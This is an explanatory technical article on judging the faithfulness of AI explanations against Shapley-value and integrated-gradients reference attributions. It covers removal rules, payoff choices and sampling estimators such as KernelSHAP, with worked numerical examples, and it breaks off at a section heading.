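# Shapley values and integrated gradients as standards for judging whether an explanation is faithful to a model

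## Why explanations are compared with a computed attribution

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people a usable account of why a model produced a particular output. The field exists because nobody writes down the rules that a modern neural network follows. Engineers choose an architecture and training data, and training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network produces good outputs. Even the people who built the network have difficulty working out from those weights what it has learned. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers do not understand how models such as Claude do most of what they do.

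*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) separates two lines of work on explaining models. Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal workings, while local explainability accounts for one output at a time. The best-studied kind of local explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. A feature may be a column in a table, a patch of an image or a word in a sentence. A positive score usually means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score that it lowered it. Attributions for images and text often appear as heat maps, with the high-scoring parts in a strong colour.

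Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods for computing such scores for text into families. Some methods delete or mask a word and measure the change in output. Others use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes, and others fit a simple model to the complex one's behaviour near the input. Shapley values form a separate family, and some researchers read off attention weights, which set how strongly a language model draws on each word when it processes another. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, that these methods can give conflicting attributions for the same model and input. Someone who receives two conflicting heat maps needs a way to tell which one to believe.

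### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation can be judged by its fidelity or its plausibility. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation reports what the model's output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two, and used a hypothetical case to show the harm this can cause.

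A hypothetical system displays a heat map over the input to help people decide whether to trust a text model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find highlighted content words sensible and highlighted punctuation odd, so they make better decisions, accepting more of the right answers and rejecting more of the wrong ones. But the highlighted text had no bearing on what the model computed, so anyone who took the map as an account of the model's reasoning would be wrong.

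The case is extreme, but any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' decisions, whether or not the explanations are faithful. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this setting, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

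### The missing right answer

A trained network's true reasoning is rarely available in a form that can be compared with a list of scores, so an explanation's fidelity can rarely be tested directly. People can't reliably judge it themselves either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, if they understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the heat map highlights a patch of sky. The model may have learned to recognise birds by their backgrounds, in which case the map is accurate and the model is flawed, or the model may be sound and the attribution method at fault. A person can't tell which is true by examining the picture more closely.

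Some researchers score explanations against datasets that supposedly contain the right answers. Dembinsky and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) published a review of evaluation metrics, and DFKI's accompanying online catalogue lists 119 papers that take this approach. Fifty of them use synthetic data, such as labels computed by a known formula from randomly drawn features, or images with a planted trigger that flips the prediction. These datasets come close to testing fidelity, assuming that a model which predicts well has learned the intended rule. The other 69 papers use human annotations, such as words that readers marked as relevant or outlines drawn around an object. Annotations test plausibility, because if a model relies on a spurious cue that the annotators didn't mark, a faithful explanation of it will score poorly.

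Another common approach is to change the input. An evaluator deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's confidence falls, or keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Sun regards these as specific diagnostic tests with known limits, since deletion can leave the model with a sentence unlike anything in its training data or remove context that it needed. In the same thesis, Sun treats all measures of fidelity as proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. To train models to explain themselves better, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also relies on approximations. Its "pseudo-ground-truth explanations" are meant to be more faithful than the model's own, but are not claimed to be fully faithful.

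### Using one method as the standard for another

If no outside answer exists to check an explanation against, an evaluator can compute a substitute from the model itself. The evaluator runs a well-regarded attribution method on the model and the input in question, and treats the resulting scores, called the reference attribution, as the standard. They then rate any other explanation of the same output by how closely it agrees with the reference attribution.

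In the DFKI catalogue, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 papers into 41 groups. One group, "mutual coherence", covers comparisons of one explanation method with another and contains 19 papers. That is well above the median of five per group, but far below the 75 for tests that remove features in order of their supposed importance. The review included only papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one, not those that merely applied it, so the total of 19 gives little indication of how many people use these comparisons.

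The practice comes in two versions. In the first, researchers trust a single method and compare everything else with it. Five of the 19 papers use Shapley values or SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating them, as that standard. One uses image occlusion, which covers parts of a picture in turn and records how the output changes, and five more use other methods. In the second version, used in seven papers, researchers look for agreement among several methods, on the theory that methods that agree are probably picking up something real. (The catalogue does not assign the remaining paper to either version.) Both versions face the objection that methods may share biases. The catalogue classifies mutual coherence under plausibility, with only a partial contribution to fidelity.

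How much a comparison can show depends on what is being judged. The clearest case is a fast attribution method built to approximate the standard. Exact Shapley values are practical only for models with fewer than about 20 to 25 features, because the calculation needs the model's output for every possible subset of them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) presents a faster approximation and measures its distance from Shapley values on three datasets and three network architectures, where it came closer than the existing methods tested. This result doesn't depend on whether Shapley values capture a model's reasoning, because the comparison measures only how closely the new method reproduces them.

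For some years, many researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, assuming that a word must matter if the network attends strongly to it. Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies from 2019 that cast doubt on this, and they conclude that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as any other. One of those studies, by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, is among the seven in the DFKI catalogue that compare several methods. But attention weights were never designed to equal a gradient or a Shapley value, so a low score shows that the two measures differ but not which is closer to the model.

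A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, trained to imitate a complex model and used to explain it. The surrogate may reproduce the complex model's predictions while using different features. To check for this, researchers have computed SHAP values for both models on the same inputs and counted how many of the top-ranked features the two models share.

The newest candidates are self-explanations, in which a language model explains, in words or scores, why it gave an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reason to doubt them, because a model generates them by the same process as any other text, with no access to a record of how it reached its prediction. However, self-explanations do carry information about a model's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models had to predict how a given model would behave, with and without seeing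 its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Attributions are used for the narrower question of whether a particular explanation names the words that drove a particular answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) proposed CC-SHAP, which uses SHAP values to find how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and then compares the two. CC-SHAP has since become a standard measure, and *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) applies it to models whose weights are stored at reduced precision.

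### Shapley values and integrated gradients

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model, the features are the members and the output is the winnings. The calculation starts with every feature absent, adds them back one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes with each addition. A feature's credit can depend on when it is added, so its Shapley value is the average of its credit over every possible order. The Shapley value is appealing as a standard because, as Ancona and colleagues show, it is the only attribution method that satisfies five conditions many researchers find reasonable. One of these is that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero.

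Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, moves all the features together in small steps from an "empty" input, which stands for their absence, to the actual input, instead of adding them one at a time. At each step it takes the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, and it adds these up along the way. The method does not appear by name in DFKI's list of standards, and the case for using it as one again rests on axioms. Like the Shapley value, it satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual and empty inputs. It extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players who each have a negligible effect. Ancona and colleagues were unsure how well this extension suits a model with a limited number of features, any of which may have a large effect. The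 two methods give identical scores for a linear model when zeros stand for absent features, but their scores can differ when features interact.

Both methods need a baseline input, which represents absence, such as a black image or a row of zeros. It is easy to confuse with the reference attribution because the literature uses "baseline" for several things. Ancona and colleagues use the word for the value that replaces a missing feature. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, it means the predictors' accuracy without explanations, which is the accuracy to beat. Elsewhere it means a random attribution that any decent method should outperform. An evaluator feeds the baseline input to the model, whereas the reference attribution is a list of scores that a method produces and that is used to judge other explanations. Changing the baseline input will often change the reference attribution.

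### A model small enough to check by hand

Consider a model with three features:

f = x1·x2² + 0.4·x3

The model outputs 1.4 for the input to explain, (1,1,1), and 0 for the baseline input, (0,0,0). Which two features mattered most?

One way to measure each feature's contribution is to set it to zero and see how much the output falls. Setting x1 to zero removes the product and lowers the output by 1, and setting x2 to zero does the same. Setting x3 to zero lowers the output by 0.4. These losses add up to 2.4, although setting all three features to zero lowers the output by only 1.4, because this method credits x1 and x2 each with the whole product, which depends on both. Someone has to decide how to split that 1 between them, because the formula doesn't determine the split even though it fully describes the model.

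Shapley values rank x1 and x2 highest, while integrated gradients ranks x2 first, x3 second and x1 last. An explanation that names x1 and x2 as the two features that mattered would therefore match the top two under Shapley values, but only x2 would be in the top two under integrated gradients.

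## Defining the Shapley reference: features, payoff and what removal means

To split the running model's product, x1·x2², between x1 and x2, the Shapley value considers every coalition, that is, every set of features that can stay in place while the others are absent. Each coalition has a payoff, written v. Here the payoff is the model's output when the features in the coalition keep their actual value of 1 and the others take the baseline value of 0. Three features make eight coalitions:

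| Features kept | Input to the model | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1,0,0) | 0 |
| x2 | (0,1,0) | 0 |
| x3 | (0,0,1) | 0.4 |
| x1, x2 | (1,1,0) | 1 |
| x1, x3 | (1,0,1) | 0.4 |
| x2, x3 | (0,1,1) | 0.4 |
| x1, x2, x3 | (1,1,1) | 1.4 |

The Shapley value of feature i, written φᵢ, averages the change in payoff when i joins each coalition S that lacks it:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

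The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes feature i, where n is the total number of features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction weights each coalition by the share of all n! orders of adding the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two. Adding x1 to the empty coalition, or to x3 alone, leaves the payoff unchanged. Adding it to x2 alone, or to x2 and x3 together, raises the payoff by 1, and these two cases have weights of 1/6 and 1/3. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5, and the same arithmetic gives 0.5 for x2. Adding x3 raises the payoff by 0.4 whichever coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The square in the formula does not affect these numbers, because the calculation only sets x2 to 0 or 1.

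Lloyd Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies four axioms. Efficiency, called completeness when applied to a model, requires the values to add up to the full coalition's payoff minus the empty coalition's, which is 1.4 here. Symmetry requires equal values for two features that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them, as x1 and x2 do. The null player axiom requires a value of zero for a feature that never changes any coalition's payoff. Additivity requires that when a payoff is the sum of other payoffs, a feature's value is the sum of its values for those payoffs, so one can divide the product and the term 0.4·x3 separately and add the results. The five conditions that Ancona and colleagues list are versions of these four plus continuity, which requires nearly identical inputs to receive nearly identical attributions.

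The axioms apply to v, which assigns a number to every coalition. A trained model takes a complete input and has no output for "x1 and x3 only", so the evaluator has to construct v from it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. Choosing the Shapley value fixes the summary, but the evaluator must still choose the features, the payoff and the removal rule. Different choices give different Shapley values for the same model and input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that these differences are large enough to make the uniqueness proof meaningless as a defence of any particular version.

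### Choosing the features

The natural features of a table are its columns. For an image, an evaluator can use single pixels or patches of neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels. For text, the features to keep or remove can be tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads), whole words, sentences or paragraphs.

Coarser features require less computation, because each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. Twelve words make 4,096 coalitions, while three phrases make eight. Coarser features also make the result easier to read, but they hide what happens inside each group.

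The choice of features can alter the ranking as well as the level of detail. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when three tokens are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each token has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two tokens form one word and the third is its own word, summing the token scores gives the words 2/3 and 1/3. But if the evaluator treats the two words as the features, each gets 1/2, because the output is 1 only when both are present. An explanation that assigns the words equal importance therefore matches the word-level reference but not the summed token scores. For this reason, the reference should use the same units as the explanation being evaluated. Summing afterwards is safe only in special cases, such as merging x1 and x2 in the running model, where the interaction is entirely within the merged group.

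### Choosing the payoff

A yes-or-no classifier has at least three possible payoffs: the probability of yes, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no) and the decision itself, scored 1 or 0. The choice of payoff can change which feature ranks as most important, even though a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021) showed this for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*

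Take a model whose log-odds are x1 + x2. Both features follow independent bell curves centred on zero, but x1 has a standard deviation of 2 and x2 a standard deviation of 1. The input to explain is x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.1, and the payoff of a coalition is the average output over the possible values of the missing features. Kumar and Chandran's formulas, which use a close approximation to the logistic curve, give these results:

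| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff with neither feature | 0 | 0.500 |
| Payoff with x1 only | 1 | 0.702 |
| Payoff with x2 only | 1.1 | 0.666 |
| Payoff with both | 2.1 | 0.906 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1 | 0.221 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 1.1 | 0.185 |

The most important feature is x2 for the log-odds but x1 for the probability, because x1 has a wider spread. When x1 is missing, the average covers many of its extreme values, and because the probability curve flattens near 0 and 1, this pulls the average towards one half. Keeping x1 removes more of that pull than keeping x2 does. The log-odds are a plain sum, so high and low values of a missing feature cancel out.

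The choice of payoff can also affect whether a feature gets any credit. If the model's output favours yes on average and both features equal their averages, each has a Shapley value of zero for the log-odds but a positive one for the probability. Learning that a feature is average doesn't change the expected log-odds, but it raises the expected probability by ruling out extreme values.

When the payoff is the model's decision, the Shapley values also depend on the decision threshold. If the running model approves a case when its output reaches 0.9, x1 and x2 together are enough for approval, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the threshold is 1.2, approval requires all three features, and each gets 1/3, although the model's output is still 1.4. The threshold also means that two nearly identical inputs on either side of it can have very different Shapley values.

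The right payoff depends on the purpose. Probability suits a claim about how likely an answer was according to the model, but it barely changes when the model is very confident. For example, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is small as a probability but lowers the log-odds by 2.3. Where the right answer is known, the payoff can also be the model's accuracy on the case, measured by its loss. Covert and colleagues describe methods of this kind, which show whether a feature made the prediction more or less correct. A feature that pushes a model towards a wrong answer would then score negatively, even though it raised the model's output for that answer. For a fidelity check, the output is normally the better payoff, since a faithful explanation has to include the causes of errors too.

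A language model that writes free text needs a different payoff, because its output is not a single number. One option is the probability the model assigns to its original answer when given only part of the prompt. Another is the similarity between the original answer and a new one the model writes from the shortened prompt. Similarity doesn't require access to probabilities, but the result depends on how it is measured. For example, "the loan is approved" and "the loan is not approved" share almost all their words, so a measure based on shared words would give little credit to the part of the prompt that reversed the decision.

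### Choosing what replaces a missing feature

The simplest removal rule, shown in the first table, gives every missing feature its value from a fixed baseline input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how arbitrary that value can be with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, the Shapley value of being male is 0 if the data code male as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where male is coded as 1, even though the person and the prediction are the same.

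A second rule is to draw the missing values from a background distribution, such as a sample of rows from the training data, ignoring the values of the kept features. The payoff is the model's average output over those draws. The resulting Shapley values, called marginal or interventional, equal the average of the fixed-baseline values over all the baselines in the sample. Suppose that in the running model each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The average output is then 0.45, and the Shapley values are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.2. They add up to 0.95, which is the output of 1.4 minus the average.

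The third rule also averages over draws, but takes the missing values only from cases that match the features kept. The results are called conditional or observational Shapley values. Both kinds of draw give the same Shapley values when features are statistically independent, because knowing one feature then gives no information about the others, but the results can differ sharply when features are correlated.

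Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the example of a model that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1,1).

| | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff with neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff with x1 only | 1 | 1 |
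| Payoff with x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Payoff with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two columns differ only when x2 alone is kept. Independent draws set x1 to 0 half the time, so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditional draws fix x1 at 1, because x1 always equals x2. This gives x2, which the model never uses, as much credit as x1, which the model copies to its output. A self-explanation naming x2 as the reason for the answer would therefore be wrong by the independent reference, even though the conditional reference ranks x2 equal to x1.

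### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

The dispute over these two rules began with an approximation in SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. They defined the payoff with conditional draws, but conditional averages are hard to compute, so they proposed independent draws as a practical substitute. Covert and colleagues reported in 2020 that the SHAP software used independent draws by default. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. Janzing and colleagues objected that independent draws were already the right method.

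Their argument rests on a distinction between a property in the world and the number that enters the computer. A person's height and weight are related in the world, but a program's height and weight fields can each take any value. The question of what made the program produce its output is about those fields. To measure the effect of one field, we set it to its actual value and let the others vary as they normally do. This is called an intervention in the study of causation, and its average effect equals the payoff from independent draws. If we instead used only cases that match the field's actual value, we would mix its effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. We don't need to know how the properties cause one another in the world, only that the inputs cause the output.

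Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Independent draws came closer to this than conditional draws did. But for a linear model that formula is the Shapley value under independent draws, so they assumed the definition in dispute, and their experiment mainly measures how far conditional draws depart from it.

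Sundararajan and Najmi raise a more practical objection to conditional draws. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional draws gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude from such scores that the model uses it. Strictly, the null player axiom still holds, because an unused feature can change the payoff when its value carries information about the others. But most people take the axiom to mean that a feature absent from the model's formula gets zero, and that version fails.

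Covert and colleagues make the strongest case for conditional draws. They argue that because a classifier's output estimates the probability of an answer given all the features, the payoff when some are missing ought to be the probability given those that remain. The laws of probability then require averaging the full model's output over the values that the missing features take when the others are as observed. In the copied-feature example, anyone who knows that x2 is 1 also knows that the output is 1, so a payoff of 0.5 for x2 alone ignores information in the data. With conditional draws, if the model predicts as well as possible and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the payoff also measures, up to a constant, how much information the kept features carry about that answer.

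Conditional draws can reveal a dependence that is not visible in the model's formula. A lender may delete a protected characteristic from its data and still train a model that reconstructs it from correlated columns. If the characteristic is included among the features to be scored, conditional draws can give it credit and so reveal the problem. Covert and colleagues concede that a feature may then look important even though the model does not use it, and that other removal rules may therefore be preferable for someone interested in the model's mechanism.

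A small change to the copied-feature example shows a drawback of each kind of draw. If the model becomes 11·x1 − 10·x2, its output stays the same on both inputs that can occur, (0,0) and (1,1). Conditional draws evaluate the model only on those inputs, so they still give 0.25 and 0.25 and cannot distinguish the two models. Independent draws now give 5.5 and −5, which accurately describe the new formula, but these large values depend on the model's outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), inputs that never occur.

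*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice should depend on the purpose, and supports this with two experiments. In the first, the researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the top features to their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with rankings from independent draws. This was expected because the test changes one input while holding the others fixed, but that is the relevant test for someone who wants to know what the lender's model responds to.

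The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model to predict it and looked for the 40 genes in the model's explanations. Sparse models tend to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, including some that matter. Conditional draws spread credit back across each group and recovered more of the 40. The model was only a means of learning about biology. Even so, a different training method that spreads weight across correlated genes gave a similar benefit with independent draws. This approach took seconds, whereas conditional draws took six hours.

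These results favour independent draws as a standard of fidelity when the explanation makes a claim about which inputs the model computes with. The 2020 paper largely agrees, recommending attributions that are true to the model for most uses of explainable AI. Conditional draws suit a claim about which information the prediction reflects. "The applicant's weight mattered" can mean either, and the evaluator has to decide which before choosing the reference. Researchers have not since agreed on one rule. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, take the conditional average as the quantity to estimate, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the way to turn a model into a game as "a source of controversy".

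### What each removal rule assumes

A fixed baseline assumes that a single input can represent the absence of information. This often fails for images, since a black baseline gives no credit to pixels that are black in the picture, even if the model relies on them. Using the mean of the data avoids the coding problem with gender, but produces a person who is half male and half female. But a fixed baseline requires no other data, and its payoffs are exact. Sundararajan and Najmi also proved a uniqueness result about the model itself, not just the game built from it. They added two axioms because the standard ones don't suffice when features vary continuously. First, changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the attributions. Second, if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Under a different set of axioms,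 the unique method is integrated gradients, which is path-based.

A fixed baseline can also be an advantage when the explanation is meant to make a specific comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant may want to hear only about things they can change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and only the other features can receive any.

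The main risk with a fixed baseline is that mixing actual and baseline values can produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data, such as a photograph scattered with black pixels or a sentence that is mostly blanks. Deletion tests carry the same risk. Training does little to determine how a model behaves on such inputs. If the model happens to treat a blank as a sign of poor writing, the Shapley values will include that effect, and an explanation that correctly reports how the model handles ordinary sentences will appear unfaithful.

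Independent draws fill in the missing features with values from a randomly chosen row of real data, ignoring the values of the kept features. The missing values fit one another, but combining them with the kept ones can produce impossible cases, such as an adult's height with an infant's weight. This is harmless if the kept and missing features are unrelated, or if the model behaves sensibly on combinations it has not seen. A stricter variant draws each missing feature separately, so the missing values may not fit one another either. For two features that are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, the average of x1·x2 is 0.5 if the draws keep rows together and 0.25 if they don't, which changes the total that the Shapley values must add up to.

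Conditional draws avoid unrealistic inputs in principle, but they require the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of kept ones, which nobody has for real data. The obvious estimate, averaging over rows that match the kept values exactly, soon fails because matches can be rare. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps only the person in question has. If every value in the input is unique, every non-empty coalition matches only that input, and all features receive equal scores regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of random noise in the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

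Researchers therefore fit a second model to estimate the conditional averages. Some assume that the features follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. Others train a generative model to fill in missing values, or a surrogate to predict the original model's output when features are hidden. Chen and colleagues consider the generative and surrogate approaches the most promising, but point out that the quality of either is hard to check because the true averages are unknown outside artificial examples. Errors in the second model carry over into the reference, adding to any sampling error in the Shapley calculation. For text, the natural equivalent is to have another language model fill the gaps with plausible words, so the scores depend partly on which words that model tends to produce.

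A developer who controls the training can avoid much of the problem by hiding features at random while the model learns. Covert and colleagues show that a model trained this way to predict as well as possible treats a blank as missing information, so its outputs on partial inputs equal the conditional averages. An evaluator who receives a finished model cannot do this, and training a new copy with hidden features would produce a reference for a different model.

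## Estimating Shapley values by sampling, and how large the error is

An exact Shapley calculation for n features needs the payoffs of all 2ⁿ coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features and 34 million for 25. Averaging the model's output over 100 background rows for each payoff multiplies the number of model calls by 100. Linear models and decision trees are simple enough for fast exact algorithms, but for most other models this growth limits exact calculation to about 20 to 25 features. A short paragraph has more words than that, and a small image has hundreds of pixels, so the evaluator has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, which gives the reference attribution its own random error.

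### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of adding the features, so the simplest estimate is an average over some of those orders, picked at random:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with the empty coalition and add the features one at a time in that order, evaluating the payoff after each addition.
3. Credit each feature with the change in payoff when it joined.
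4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

The empty and full coalitions are the same in every order, so each order requires n − 1 new payoffs. Some versions draw separate orders for each feature. Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that going through whole orders instead halves the number of payoffs to compute, because each one is used for both the feature that has just joined and the one that joins next.

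In the running model, x1 raises the payoff by 1 if x2 is already there when it joins, and by 0 otherwise. Each case has a probability of one half, so the credit has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average over m independent orders has a standard error of 0.5/√m. Whatever x1 doesn't get of the product goes to x2, and x3 always gets 0.4. Four orders can give five results:

| Orders crediting x1 | Chance | Estimates for x1, x2, x3 | Top two |
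|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0, 1, 0.4 | x2, x3 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.4 | x2, x3 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | x1, x2 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.4 | x1, x3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1, 0, 0.4 | x1, x3 |

x1 and x2 have the largest exact Shapley values, but the estimate gets the top two wrong 10 times in 16. Using it as the reference would therefore usually penalize a correct explanation that names x1 and x2. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 orders, and even then the estimate gets the top two wrong in about 3.5% of runs and has a tie with x3 in another 2%. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many orders.

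Every row of the table adds up to 1.4 because permutation sampling satisfies completeness no matter how few orders the evaluator draws. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a different estimator, KernelSHAP, which fits a regression. It approximates each coalition's payoff by a plain sum, v(∅) plus the scores φᵢ of the features in the coalition. The scores must add up to the correct total, and within that constraint the regression chooses the ones that minimise the squared error over all other coalitions, weighted by

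w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n,|S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. If the regression includes every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, even when a plain sum describes the payoffs badly. In the running model all six partial coalitions have equal weight. The best-fitting sum misses four of their payoffs by 0.5, and its coefficients are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

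To make fewer calls, KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random with probabilities proportional to these weights and fits the regression to the sample. It computes one payoff for each distinct coalition drawn, plus two for the empty and full coalitions. Small samples can produce misleading scores here too. For example, if the sample contains only {x1}, with a payoff of 0, and {x3}, with a payoff of 0.4, the regression gives x1 a score of 0, x3 a score of 0.4, and x2 the remaining 1.

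The most accurate estimator for a given number of calls depends on the model. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, KernelSHAP needed fewer calls than a method that sampled separately for each feature. Chen and colleagues compared several estimators on tree-based models, and KernelSHAP with paired samples (explained below) converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features. With 280 features, the best methods treated features separately and used more calls on those whose credits vary most. Many features in a large model have almost no effect, and these methods soon stop using calls on them. On an image classifier with 784 pixels, Ancona and colleagues found KernelSHAP less accurate than plain permutation sampling.

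For some years it was unclear whether KernelSHAP also had a systematic error. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran it 250 times on one prediction of an income model and found that nearly all the error was random variation. They also built a provably unbiased version, but on their four datasets it needed roughly 20 to 1,300 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. An optional penalty in the SHAP software reduces noise but introduces a more easily avoided bias by shrinking scores towards zero. Ancona and colleagues therefore turned it off for their comparison, and anyone computing a reference should do the same.

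### Pairing each sample with its opposite

Pairing each random order with its reverse removes the sampling error in the running model. If x2 comes before x1 in one order, it comes after x1 in the other, so x1 gets 1 once and 0 once, which averages to exactly 0.5. One pair of orders therefore gives the exact Shapley values and requires computing six payoffs.

The equivalent for KernelSHAP is to pair each coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. Adding the complements {x2, x3} and {x1, x2} to the two-coalition sample above changes the fitted scores from 0, 1 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

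Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that this works for any game whose interactions involve at most two features. For these games, a single pair of orders gives exact Shapley values, and so does paired KernelSHAP once the sample is varied enough to determine the scores. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), the SHAP software begins with the 2n coalitions that contain only one feature or lack only one, and these are also enough for an exact answer in such games.

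The general reason, as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) show in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, is that any payoff splits into two parts:

v(S) = ½ [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] + ½ [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]

Here Sᶜ is the complement of S. The second part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and all its Shapley values are zero, so it only adds noise to an estimate. Pairing cancels that part. For a product of two features, the remaining part is a plain sum, so each feature's credit is the same in every order.

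Pairing each order with its reverse still leaves some error when three or more features interact. The model from the previous section outputs 1 only when three tokens are all present, so the last token in any order gets the full credit of 1. In the reverse order, that credit goes to the token that was originally first. Averaging the two orders gives scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, although each token's Shapley value is 1/3. Mayer and Wüthrich tested a five-feature game in which two features interacted only with each other and the other three interacted in a more complex way. One pair of orders gave exact values for the first two features but gave another feature 1.48 when its true value was 0.60.

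Pairing can also waste calls. Suppose the payoff is 1 when x3 is present with exactly one of x1 and x2, and 0 otherwise. Then x3 gets a credit of 1 if it joins second and 0 if it joins first or last. Reversing an order leaves the middle feature in the middle, so the reverse always gives x3 the same credit, and a fresh random order would be more informative. *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition for when pairing helps a family of estimators for the same number of calls, and shows that pairing can increase the error when the condition fails.

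In practice, pairing usually helps a lot. Covert and Lee found that it made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average over four datasets, and in tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, the unpaired versions of their estimator did worse on every dataset shown. Pairing is a sensible default, but only measuring the standard error can show whether it has worked for a particular model.

### Shapley values as ground truth for faster methods

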